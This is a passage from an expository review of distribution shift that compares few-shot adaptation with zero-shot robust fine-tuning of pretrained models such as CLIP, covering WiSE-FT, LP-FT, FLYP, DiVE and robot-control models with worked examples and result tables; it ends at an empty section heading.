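# Few-shot adaptation to a new distribution compared with zero-shot robust fine-tuning of large pretrained models

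## Testing without target labels and adapting with a few

Machine-learning models tend to lose accuracy on data that differ from their training data. A tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals may misread slides from another that stains its tissue differently. The plentiful labelled examples come from the *source distribution*, and the new data on which the model will be judged come from the *target distribution*. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. One response is *robust fine-tuning*, in which developers train on source data with a method they hope will stay accurate on targets for which they have no labels. Another is *few-shot adaptation*, in which they label a few target examples and use them to update the model.

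### Pretrained models, embeddings and linear probes

Either way, work usually starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already gone through training on a large general collection of data, such as hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Such a network works in two stages. Most of its layers turn an input, say a photograph, into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, the *embedding*, which condenses the features that earlier training made useful. A last layer, the *head*, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole predictor as

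$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

where $g_B(x)$ is the embedding of the input $x$, $B$ stands for all the parameters below the head, and $v$ for the head's weights.

Fine-tuning starts $B$ at its pretrained value $B_0$, then changes $v$ and $B$ together by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to reduce the error on labelled examples. A *linear probe* keeps $B$ at $B_0$ and learns only $v$. This takes much less compute, because the network computes each embedding once and only an ordinary linear classifier has to be trained. The probe also has far fewer weights to learn, but still many for few-shot adaptation. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, a two-class probe has about a thousand weights, and there may be sixteen labelled target examples to fit them to.

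Pretraining improves accuracy on the source data a good deal. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50, a standard image network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) rose from 94% to 98% with pretraining on the ImageNet picture collection. But an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned to 98% on CIFAR-10 scores only 82% on STL, another set of photographs with nearly the same classes.

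### N source labels and M target labels

Write $p_S(x,y)$ for the source distribution and $p_T(x,y)$ for the target, where $y$ is the label of input $x$. A developer has $N$ labelled examples from $p_S$ and $M$ from $p_T$, with $M \ll N$. The model's score is its average accuracy on a held-out test set from $p_T$. When $M = 0$, this is *zero-shot evaluation*, the setting robust fine-tuning is designed for. When $M > 0$, it is *few-shot adaptation*. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup with $M$ between 4 and 256. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (Xue, Payani and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same setup, with 2 to 32 target examples per class, and assumes that source and target share one set of labels. This differs from the older problem of "few-shot learning", where the few examples introduce classes that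 are new to the model.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their setting from robust fine-tuning, whose methods train on source data and are then tested on the target "without any exposure to labeled target data". They claim that such methods "fundamentally cannot handle the problem settings we consider". This claim is narrower than it sounds because it depends on the premise that some of their test distributions are mutually exclusive, so that no single predictor does well on all of them. Whether that premise holds depends on the kind of shift.

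$M$ is hard to count when many labelled examples come from the same source. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a tumour detector from scratch on slides from three Dutch hospitals and tested it on a different hospital. It classified 71.0% of the tissue patches correctly. When they moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose to 82.9%. Accuracy varied widely across the ten runs behind each figure, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.8 points, but probably not enough to explain the twelve-point gap between the averages. The added slide held about 6% of the hospital's 85,054 patches, so $M$ could be counted as 1 slide or as some 5,000 patches, which are much alike because they come from the same slide. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), who adapt models to new hospitals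 in *AutoAdapt*, count patients because a longer recording of one patient adds windows of data but no independent evidence.

Labelled target examples can also help developers set the learning rate and decide when to stop training. Examples used this way, rather than for training itself, form a *target validation set*. Xue and colleagues point out that earlier few-shot studies tuned settings on a hypothetical large validation set. If a method trains on sixteen target labels and its developers use a thousand more to choose the settings, it needs 1,016 labels in total.

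### Terms that overlap

"Zero-shot" has two meanings in this literature. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced the WiSE-FT method, uses "zero-shot model" to mean a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned for a task, or more plainly, an *untuned model*. One example is CLIP, which learned from about 400 million image-text pairs and can classify images without task-specific training. In zero-shot evaluation, the model has seen no labels from the target, but it may have been fine-tuned on a million source labels.

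"Few labels" is ambiguous too. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, fine-tune models on as little as one ImageNet image per class and then test them on shifted images such as sketches and sculptures. All the labels come from the source, so $N$ is small and $M$ is still zero. The results therefore don't show what a few target labels would do.

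In an intermediate setting, developers have target inputs but no labels for them. Koh and colleagues distinguish two ways of using these inputs. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses a large pool of them to train a separate model for each target, while test-time adaptation makes a lighter update from a small batch.

| Setting | Labelled source examples | Target data before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | none | none |
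| Robust fine-tuning | many | none |
| Low-shot robustness | few | none |
| Unsupervised or test-time adaptation | many | inputs without labels |
| Few-shot adaptation | many | a few labelled examples |

### What can change between source and target

In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A camera trap (a motion-triggered wildlife camera) in a new forest has different light, vegetation and camera angle, but an ocelot in the picture is still an ocelot. One predictor could in principle be right on every such distribution, but learning it is difficult. Broad pretraining should help. According to *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026), the training data of a model like CLIP come from so many sources that they may already cover the target inputs.

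The proportions of groups can also change. Koh and colleagues write a distribution as a mixture $\sum_d q_d P_d$ of domains $d$, which may be regions, hospitals or kinds of user. In a *subpopulation shift*, the test domains all occur in training, but their weights $q_d$ differ. A model that classifies land use from satellite images gets 55.3% right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of test images from Africa. Koh and colleagues call the problem *domain generalization* when the test domains, such as a new hospital, do not occur in training.

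Finally, the relation between input and label can change (a *Y|X shift*), so the same input calls for a different prediction. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that this is common in tabular data and much less so in images. People label a given picture consistently, whereas a table usually lacks some column that affects the label. For example, if a table omits local wage levels, two workers with the same age, schooling and occupation can have different odds of earning $50,000 because they live in different US states.

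These categories overlap. Suppose that cases with the same recorded inputs belong to two groups, one always positive and one always negative, and that nobody recorded the group. Then a change in group proportions is a Y|X shift. In *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs for a given label does not, as when a disease becomes more common without changing its symptoms. By Bayes' rule, this also changes $p(y \mid x)$, but it can often be corrected without target labels because only the label frequencies are assumed to change. The method in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation* estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled inputs and reweights the predictions to match.

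Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, classify shifts differently, by the stage of processing they disturb. Corrupted pixels are an input-level shift, unfamiliar kinds of vegetable within the class "vegetables" are a feature-level shift, and a changed link between features and label is an output-level shift. Real transfers can combine several of these shifts. Wang and colleagues consider a hospital where the patients and sensors differ from those in the source data and the outcome to predict is only partly related to the one the pretrained model learned.

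### Two sites with identical inputs

Cases with identical recorded inputs might be 90% positive at site A but only 20% positive at site B. A predictor that has only those inputs must treat all these cases alike. Its accuracy will be 90% at A and 20% at B if it answers "positive", or 10% at A and 80% at B if it answers "negative".

Randomizing does not solve the problem. A predictor that answers "positive" with probability $q$ has an accuracy of $0.1 + 0.8q$ at A and $0.8 - 0.6q$ at B. The two are equal at $q = 0.5$, so the best accuracy anyone can guarantee across both sites is 50%. More source data from A would only strengthen the case for "positive". Unlabelled cases from B would not help either, since they look exactly like those from A.

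Now label ten cases from B and go with the majority. Counting a tie as a failure, the vote picks the right answer, "negative", whenever at most four of the ten are positive:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.967.$$

Ten labels are therefore enough, about 97% of the time, to raise accuracy at B from 20% to 80%, the most any predictor could achieve from these inputs. Three labels would lead to the right choice about 90% of the time, and one label would do so 80% of the time. So few labels suffice because 20% is far from one half. If the rate at B were 45%, ten labels would produce a majority of negatives only about half the time, though a wrong choice would then lower accuracy by just ten points.

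The example makes few-shot adaptation look easier than it is, because there is only one thing to learn. A real model faces many different inputs, and the relation between input and label may change for only some of them, so ten labels spread over all of them help much less. Zeng and colleagues try to address this by looking for an embedding $\phi(X)$ for which the average label given $\phi(X)$ differs between source and target in a way that is simple enough to learn from a few examples.

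*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that source-only methods can fail even when $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. In one of its examples, the inputs are points on a line, and a classifier is a threshold that labels everything to its left 1 and everything else 0. The source points sit at $\xi, 3\xi, 5\xi, \dots$ and are all labeled 0. The target points sit in the gaps, at $0, 2\xi, 4\xi, \dots$, and are all labeled 1. No point has two different labels, so the covariate-shift assumption holds. Making $\xi$ smaller packs the points more tightly and brings the two input distributions as close as one likes on every interval. One threshold fits the source perfectly and another fits the target perfectly, but the threshold that fits the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

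Their theorems cover any algorithm that has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples but no target labels. Covariate shift and similar inputs together do not guarantee success, nor do covariate shift and the existence of a classifier that works well on both distributions. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), covariate shift adds nothing once the inputs are similar and such a classifier exists, and the results may be drastically different when some target labels are available. A popular remedy is to train the network so that source and target embeddings look alike. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a counterexample in which adaptation fails despite similar embeddings and low source error.

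The points on the line also show that the kinds of shift can be hard to tell apart. Source and target have no input in common, so we cannot tell from the data whether the labelling rule changed between them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves that the usual measure of Y|X shift is ill-defined when the two sets of inputs do not match, and that nobody can estimate it from samples.

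These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every shift. But many real shifts are easier than interleaved points on a line, and a source-only method may do well on them.

### What each approach has going for it

The main argument for zero-shot robustness is that often nobody can label the target data, which may not even exist during training. For example, a company that builds a diagnostic model from a few hospitals' data intends to sell it to other hospitals. Koh and colleagues note that collecting training data that cover every domain of interest is often infeasible.

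There may also be too many targets to label. The camera-trap dataset in WILDS covers 323 cameras and 182 classes, with 48 cameras set aside for the final test. Labelling ten pictures from each of those 48 would take only 480 labels, but about a third of all pictures contain no animal, and ocelots appear in about 3%. At that rate, ten random pictures from a camera would include no ocelot about three times in four, and an annotator who wanted eight ocelots would have to look through about 270 pictures. Papers that report "eight labels per class" don't count the time spent searching. The search takes longest for rare and endangered species, which ecologists often most want to track.

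Some shifts go unnoticed, so no one collects new labels for them. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that even within one hospital, a different scanner or technician can affect a model considerably. Other shifts are expensive or dangerous to label. Xue and colleagues give the example of driving data from severe weather, which is rare in some regions and risky to collect. In the intensive-care data that Wang and colleagues use, an outcome such as acute kidney injury yields one independent label per patient, and each task in one group of prediction tasks has only 8 to 30 positive patients.

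The case for few-shot adaptation is that the target is often a single known place where someone could label a few dozen cases within a week. Lee and colleagues call small labelled target sets cost-effective, and cite earlier work in which using them substantially outperformed methods that use no target labels. The labelling cost grows with the number of targets, however, because each needs its own labels, whereas one robust model would serve them all.

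Target labels provide information that source data cannot. Several features may predict the label equally well in the source data, which doesn't show which of them will still predict it in the target. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, hair colour is correlated with gender in the source data, so a classifier can do well at predicting hair colour partly by using gender. This *spurious correlation* disappears in a target set where each combination of hair colour and gender is equally common. Each labelled target example on which a hair-based and a gender-based classifier disagree is evidence for one over the other, and a few such examples are enough to distinguish them. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that even a small target dataset reveals a lot about which features still work.

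Fine-tuning on a handful of examples may also fit their quirks instead of the general pattern, and having so few examples makes it hard to tell which adaptation method is best. In Wang and colleagues' most extreme tests, each adaptation set had between one and six positive patients. A single patient may then determine which method appears best, so they included a rule that falls back towards a default method when there is little evidence.

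## Fine-tuning CLIP with no labels from the shifted test sets

Robust fine-tuning has its best results in image classification with CLIP. Developers fine-tune CLIP on a large labelled source set, usually ImageNet, and test it on sketches, images of sculptures and other kinds of picture for which they gave it no labels. CLIP already classifies many of these pictures well before fine-tuning, so the difficulty is to learn from the source labels without losing that ability.

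### How CLIP classifies from class names

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image $x$ into an embedding $g(x)$, and the other turns a piece of text $s$ into an embedding $h(s)$ with the same number of entries. Both embeddings have length one, so their inner product is large when they point in similar directions. In pretraining, the networks receive a batch of $n$ images with their captions and adjust their weights to reduce the *contrastive loss*

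$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{g(x_i)\cdot h(s_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{g(x_i)\cdot h(s_k)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{g(x_i)\cdot h(s_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{g(x_k)\cdot h(s_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is small when image $i$ matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ matches its own image better than the other images. The constant $\tau$ scales the similarities.

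To classify an image, CLIP embeds a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This needs no labelled images. If the caption embeddings are the columns of a matrix $W$, the class scores for an image $x$ are $g(x)^\top W$. So $W$ is a head like the one a linear probe learns, except that it comes from the text network. Fine-tuning can start from this head.

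### What fine-tuning on ImageNet gains and loses

ImageNet has 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these photographs and tested it on five other sets that reuse ImageNet's class names. ImageNet-V2 was collected in the same way as the original test set. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in various scenes. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

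Wortsman and colleagues' main table uses the CLIP version ViT-L/14@336px. CLIP's developers report that this model scores 76.2% on ImageNet without tuning and averages 73.3% over the five shifted sets, while a linear classifier trained on the ImageNet labels scores 85.4% and 71.8%. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the image network, ImageNet accuracy rose to 86.2%, but the average over the shifted sets fell to 68.6%.

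After fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy rose by about six points on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by twelve on ImageNet-A and nine on ImageNet-R. A plausible reason is that training on ImageNet labels reinforces any feature that helps classify ImageNet photographs, including textures and backgrounds that are missing from a sketch or a sculpture. Nothing in the training data rewards keeping the features needed to recognize sketches.

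Accuracy on the source data also says little about accuracy on the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for ten epochs (passes through the data) at two learning rates, $3\cdot10^{-5}$ and $3\cdot10^{-6}$. The results differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 on the shifted sets. A developer with only ImageNet labels would have no good reason to prefer the better setting. Some later methods, such as AutoFT, use labelled target examples to make this choice.

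### Effective robustness

A model's score on sketches may improve just because it has become a better classifier in general. To separate this from robustness, Wortsman and colleagues use a measure that Taori and colleagues had introduced. Models trained only on ImageNet follow a regular trend, in which their accuracy on a shifted set is close to some function $\beta$ of their ImageNet accuracy. On a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy $p$ by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the trend is roughly a straight line. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is its distance above this trend:

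$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\big).$$

The linear classifier above gained 9.2 points on ImageNet and lost 1.5 on the shifted sets. Its effective robustness fell by more than 1.5 points, because $\beta$ rises with ImageNet accuracy. If $\beta$ rose by 8 points, for example, effective robustness would fall by 9.5 points.

According to Taori and colleagues, no training method designed for robustness had achieved a substantial $\rho$ consistently across these shifts. Untuned CLIP was the first model to do so. But $\rho$ measures how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what the trend predicts, and a user of the model mostly cares about $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}$ itself.

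### WiSE-FT averages the old and new weights

WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) has two steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on the source data in the ordinary way, which takes its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. They then average each old weight with the corresponding new one, using a mixing coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

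The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value that Wortsman and colleagues recommend when nothing is known about the target, ViT-L/14@336px beat both its untuned and fully fine-tuned versions on all six test sets.

| Test set | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
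| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

(The untuned scores come from Wortsman and colleagues' own run and differ slightly from those of CLIP's developers.)

Averaging the weights of the two models scores between five and six points higher on both ImageNet and the shifted sets than choosing one of the models at random, with equal probability, for each image. Random choice would score halfway between the two models, at 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets.

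When only the head has changed, it is easy to see what the averaging does. Both models share the embedding $g(x)$, so

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1,$$

and averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Each model counts for more where the gap between its best and second-best class is wide. Wortsman and colleagues found that this gap was wider for the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and wider for the untuned one under distribution shift. When the two disagreed on a picture, the untuned model won more often than it lost on all the shifted sets except ImageNet-V2.

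This algebra fails once fine-tuning also changes the layers below the head, because the network's output is not linear in their weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting weights gives a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging apparently works here because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. Why this happens is still an open question.

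Wortsman and colleagues also report results for an "optimal $\alpha$", which they chose using each test set's labels. For their two CLIP models, this raised average accuracy on the shifted sets by at most half a point over $\alpha = 0.5$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ is a fair zero-shot result. That setting was less safe for BASIC-L, a stronger image-text model. BASIC-L scored 84.1% on the shifted sets before fine-tuning, 76.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 83.4% with WiSE-FT at $\alpha = 0.5$. Only the $\alpha$ chosen with test labels beat the untuned model, at 85.0%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.9% at $\alpha = 0.5$, but a developer who cared only about the shifted sets and had no labels from them would have done better to leave BASIC-L alone.

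### Satellite images, camera traps and video

CLIP does well on ImageNet before fine-tuning, but satellite and camera-trap images are harder for it. Wortsman and colleagues tested both kinds of image with datasets from the WILDS benchmark. In FMoW, the model classifies land and building use from satellite images, and the test images come from later years than the training images. The score under shift is accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate. In iWildCam, the model identifies animals in photos from cameras that were not in the training data. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

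| Test | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, source test set | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, worst region under shift | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, cameras seen in training | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

Untuned CLIP does equally badly on the new cameras and the training cameras. Most of the improvement under shift here comes from ordinary fine-tuning on source labels. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with untuned CLIP's adds 6.2 points on the new cameras and 3.5 in FMoW's worst region, which is notable given how weak untuned CLIP is. WiSE-FT, the averaged model, still scores almost ten points lower on the new cameras than on the training cameras.

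The paper's largest gain is on YTBB-Robust, which tests whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring frames of a video. WiSE-FT beats the fine-tuned classifier there by 23 points, but this gain only recovers accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Untuned CLIP scores 95.8%, fine-tuning lowers this to 66.5%, and WiSE-FT raises it to 89.7%, still about six points below untuned CLIP.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried WiSE-FT with very few source labels. They trained linear classifiers on 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 images per class from seven datasets and tested them on the same datasets. With one image per class, the untuned model beat the trained classifier, and a small $\alpha$ worked best. With more images, a larger $\alpha$ was better. These experiments had no distribution shift, so they show that averaging protects against overfitting to a small training set, not that it improves robustness to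 shift.

One low-data comparison does include shifted test sets. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 16 images per ImageNet class, or 16,000 labels in total. The untuned model scored 68.3% on ImageNet, 77.6% on ImageNet-R and 48.2% on ImageNet Sketch. WiSE-FT with all weights trained reached 72.4%, 78.5% and 49.7%. CoOp, which leaves the networks unchanged and learns the wording of the captions as a set of numbers, reached 71.7%, 75.3% and 47.9%. Both methods improved on ImageNet, but only WiSE-FT also improved on the shifted sets, by 0.9 and 1.5 points. CoOp lost 2.3 and 0.3 points on them.

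### Training the head before the rest

To explain why fine-tuning harms accuracy under shift, Kumar and colleagues study linear networks. They prove that when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, fine-tuning all the weights distorts the features and does better than a linear probe on the source distribution but worse on the target.

In a small example of the mechanism, each input has two coordinates and the correct answer is $y = x_1 + x_2$. The network computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a head weight $v$. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the correct head is $v = 1$. The source data contain only the input $(1, 0)$, and the target input is $(0, 1)$. The correct answer for both is 1.

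A linear probe keeps $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, learns $v = 1$, and predicts the target correctly. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v b_1 = 1$. Under gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$, so training stops at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model now fits the source data perfectly, but $b_2$ is still 1 because the source data don't involve it, so the model predicts $v b_2 \approx 0.79$ for the target instead of 1.

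A bad starting head does more harm. Starting from $v = 3$, fine-tuning ends at $v \approx 2.85$ and $b_1 \approx 0.35$. The fine-tuned model fits the source mainly by shrinking the feature, and it predicts 2.85 for the target.

The remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole model from there (*LP-FT*). In the example, the probe already fits the source data, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and does not change the feature. With real data some error remains, but the early updates no longer have to compensate for a random head.

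LP-FT depends on the pretrained features being good. If pretraining had left $b_2$ at 0.5, the probe would predict 0.5 for the target. A single labelled target example would reveal this mistake, but more source data would not.

A random head also cannot fully explain CLIP's loss of accuracy on the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues started from the head that CLIP's text network supplies, which already gave 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, and fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by almost five points. A good starting head evidently does not prevent fine-tuning on a million source images from shifting the features towards ImageNet.

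### Keeping the contrastive loss

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP drops the text network after building the head and trains with the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. *Finetune like you pretrain* (*FLYP*; Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping the contrastive loss from pretraining. The method turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon", treats the image and caption as a matched pair, and updates both networks. The fine-tuned model still classifies from captions.

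Goyal and colleagues claim that FLYP consistently outperforms methods designed for this kind of fine-tuning, but say that why it works is still an open question. One flaw in FLYP is that its loss counts the caption of one lemon image as a wrong match for another lemon image in the same batch, even though both have the same caption. In a batch of 512 random ImageNet images, about 130 pairs share a class. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) changes the loss so that an image can have several correct captions.

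Kim and colleagues also found a cheaper way to do WiSE-FT's averaging. Their R-Adapter freezes the pretrained weights and trains small linear modules between the layers, 13% as many parameters as the CLIP networks contain. If $W$ is a pretrained weight matrix and $A$ the module that follows it, the combined layer is $W(I + A)$. Multiplying $A$ by $\alpha$ gives

$$W(I + \alpha A) = (1-\alpha)\,W + \alpha\,W(I + A),$$

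which is exactly the average of the old and new layers. Developers can therefore change $\alpha$ without storing two full models.

### Difference Vector Equalization and comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* that FLYP still disturbs the arrangement of CLIP's embeddings. They measured the distances between all pairs of embeddings for a set of captioned photographs before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.825 with FLYP and 0.981 with their own method, DiVE.

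DiVE keeps FLYP's loss and adds a constraint, which it applies to about three million captioned web images that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning task. For each image and caption it computes the *difference vector*, the new embedding minus the old one. Writing $d_x$ for an image's difference vector, $d_s$ for its caption's, and $m$ for a running average of both, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|d_x - m\|^2 + \|d_s - m\|^2 + \|d_x - d_s\|^2\Big],$$

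where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a batch of these web images and $\lambda = 1000$. The constraint lets embeddings move, provided that they all move by the same vector. Distances between them then stay the same. Suzuki and colleagues also tried SnD, an existing method that holds the image embeddings in place, and it did worse on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, perhaps because it left the model too little freedom to learn.

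They chose $\lambda$ on ImageNet's validation set and stopped training according to source accuracy, so DiVE used no target labels. Their results for ViT-B/16 also show how the older methods compare:

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 | 35.7 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
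| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |

The last column is the average accuracy on ten datasets with other classes, such as flowers, aircraft and textures, which the model still classifies from class names. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet sharply reduced accuracy on some of these datasets. On flower species, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 16.0%, but only to 66.0% with DiVE.

There is little clear progress since WiSE-FT on the shifted sets, which matter more for the comparison with few-shot adaptation. Suzuki and colleagues leave WiSE-FT out of this comparison because they treat weight averaging as a separate technique that can be combined with DiVE. But Wortsman and colleagues reported that WiSE-FT with ViT-B/16 reached 81.7% on ImageNet and averaged 63.0% on the same five shifted sets, against DiVE's 82.5% and 63.2%. The untuned models in the two papers have similar scores on every set except ObjectNet,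 where the papers probably used different class names. Without ObjectNet, the averages are 64.7% for DiVE and 64.4% for WiSE-FT. DiVE also improved only modestly on ordinary fine-tuning for new cameras in iWildCam (37.2 against 35.0) and for FMoW's worst region (42.3 against 39.2). LP-FT did not help on the new cameras.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compared several of these methods on ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model. WiSE-FT had the highest average accuracy under shift, 58.05%, but this was only 0.6 points above the untuned model, and its ImageNet accuracy was 70.20%, compared with 74.86% for ordinary fine-tuning. FLYP scored 55.32% under shift, below both the untuned model (57.44%) and ordinary fine-tuning (56.59%). In Suzuki and colleagues' table, by contrast, FLYP beats ordinary fine-tuning by more than four points. The ranking seems to depend on the model and the training settings,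 so a developer can't rely on a published ranking without some way to check it on the target distribution.

Methods that defend against *adversarial* changes, where an attacker alters pixels to fool the model, can lower accuracy under natural shifts. In the same comparison, one such method, FARE, raised accuracy on attacked images from 8.82% to 13.43% but cut average accuracy under shift from 57.44% to 41.56%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports that "robust CLIP" does worse than plain CLIP in most of its tests with natural variation.

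### Fine-tuning for robot control

Fine-tuning does the same damage to robot-control models, which it trains for an entirely new task. A *vision-language-action model* starts as a network that answers questions about images, and developers fine-tune it to output robot arm movements. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) further fine-tuned OpenVLA, a widely used open model of this type, on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. They then froze it and trained a linear probe on its visual features to recognize 100 ImageNet classes. The probe's accuracy fell from 79.88% before this further fine-tuning to 77.48% after it.

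A second test compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the question-answering model it came from. Prismatic had to say which of several boards showed a given sign or symbol, and OpenVLA had to put a carrot on that board. Prismatic scored 62% on both public information signs and weather icons, while OpenVLA scored 24% on the signs and 32% on the icons. Placing a carrot is harder than giving an answer, which might explain part of the gap, but clumsy movement is unlikely to be the main cause because both models scored 69% when the instruction named a colour. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA can still recognise colours because robot training data contain them, while weather icons never appear in those data.

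When Kachaev and colleagues froze the image network to protect its features, the robot succeeded in 1% to 5% of attempts under each of 13 shifted conditions, against 23% to 81% with ordinary fine-tuning. They got better results by training all the parts while pulling the model's middle-layer features towards those of a separate, frozen vision network. Success rose in 12 of the 13 conditions, and the probe's accuracy reached 82.13%. That is higher than before fine-tuning, so the method must be adding knowledge from the second network as well as protecting what the model already had. It did little for weather icons and traffic signs.

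In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) kept two copies of the image network, one frozen and one trainable, and fed both embeddings to the rest of the model. They also wrote the robot's movements as strings of digits and mixed ordinary image-and-text data into the training. When they rephrased the instruction to pick up a can, standard OpenVLA's success rate fell from 36.7% to 12.1%, while their version's fell from 90.3% to 84.5%. Their visual tests are harder to interpret, because standard OpenVLA did better with altered backgrounds and lighting (52.4%) than with scenes that resembled its training data (35.0%). In the altered scenes, adding the frozen copy to a model that already had the other two changes raised success from 73.1% to 76.6%.

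### Most of these shifts leave the labels alone

The tests above change a picture's style, where and when it was taken, the camera, or the wording of an instruction, but they barely change what the labels mean. A sketch of a lemon is still labeled "lemon", and "get the can" means the same movement as "grasp the can". These are mostly covariate shifts, with some change in how common each class is, as when different animals live near a new camera. FMoW may be a partial exception, since buildings that look alike from above could have different uses on different continents.

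A single predictor can therefore be accurate on both source and target. People come close to this. Wortsman and colleagues note that they often reach similar accuracy across these image sets. Pretraining on web captions gives CLIP a rough version of such a predictor, and the methods in this section try to preserve it while using source labels to improve it.

WiSE-FT would not help with the two sites described earlier, where identical inputs have opposite correct answers. For any value of $\alpha$, the averaged network is a single function of those inputs, so it gives the same answer at both sites.

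## Adapting CLIP with a few labelled images per class

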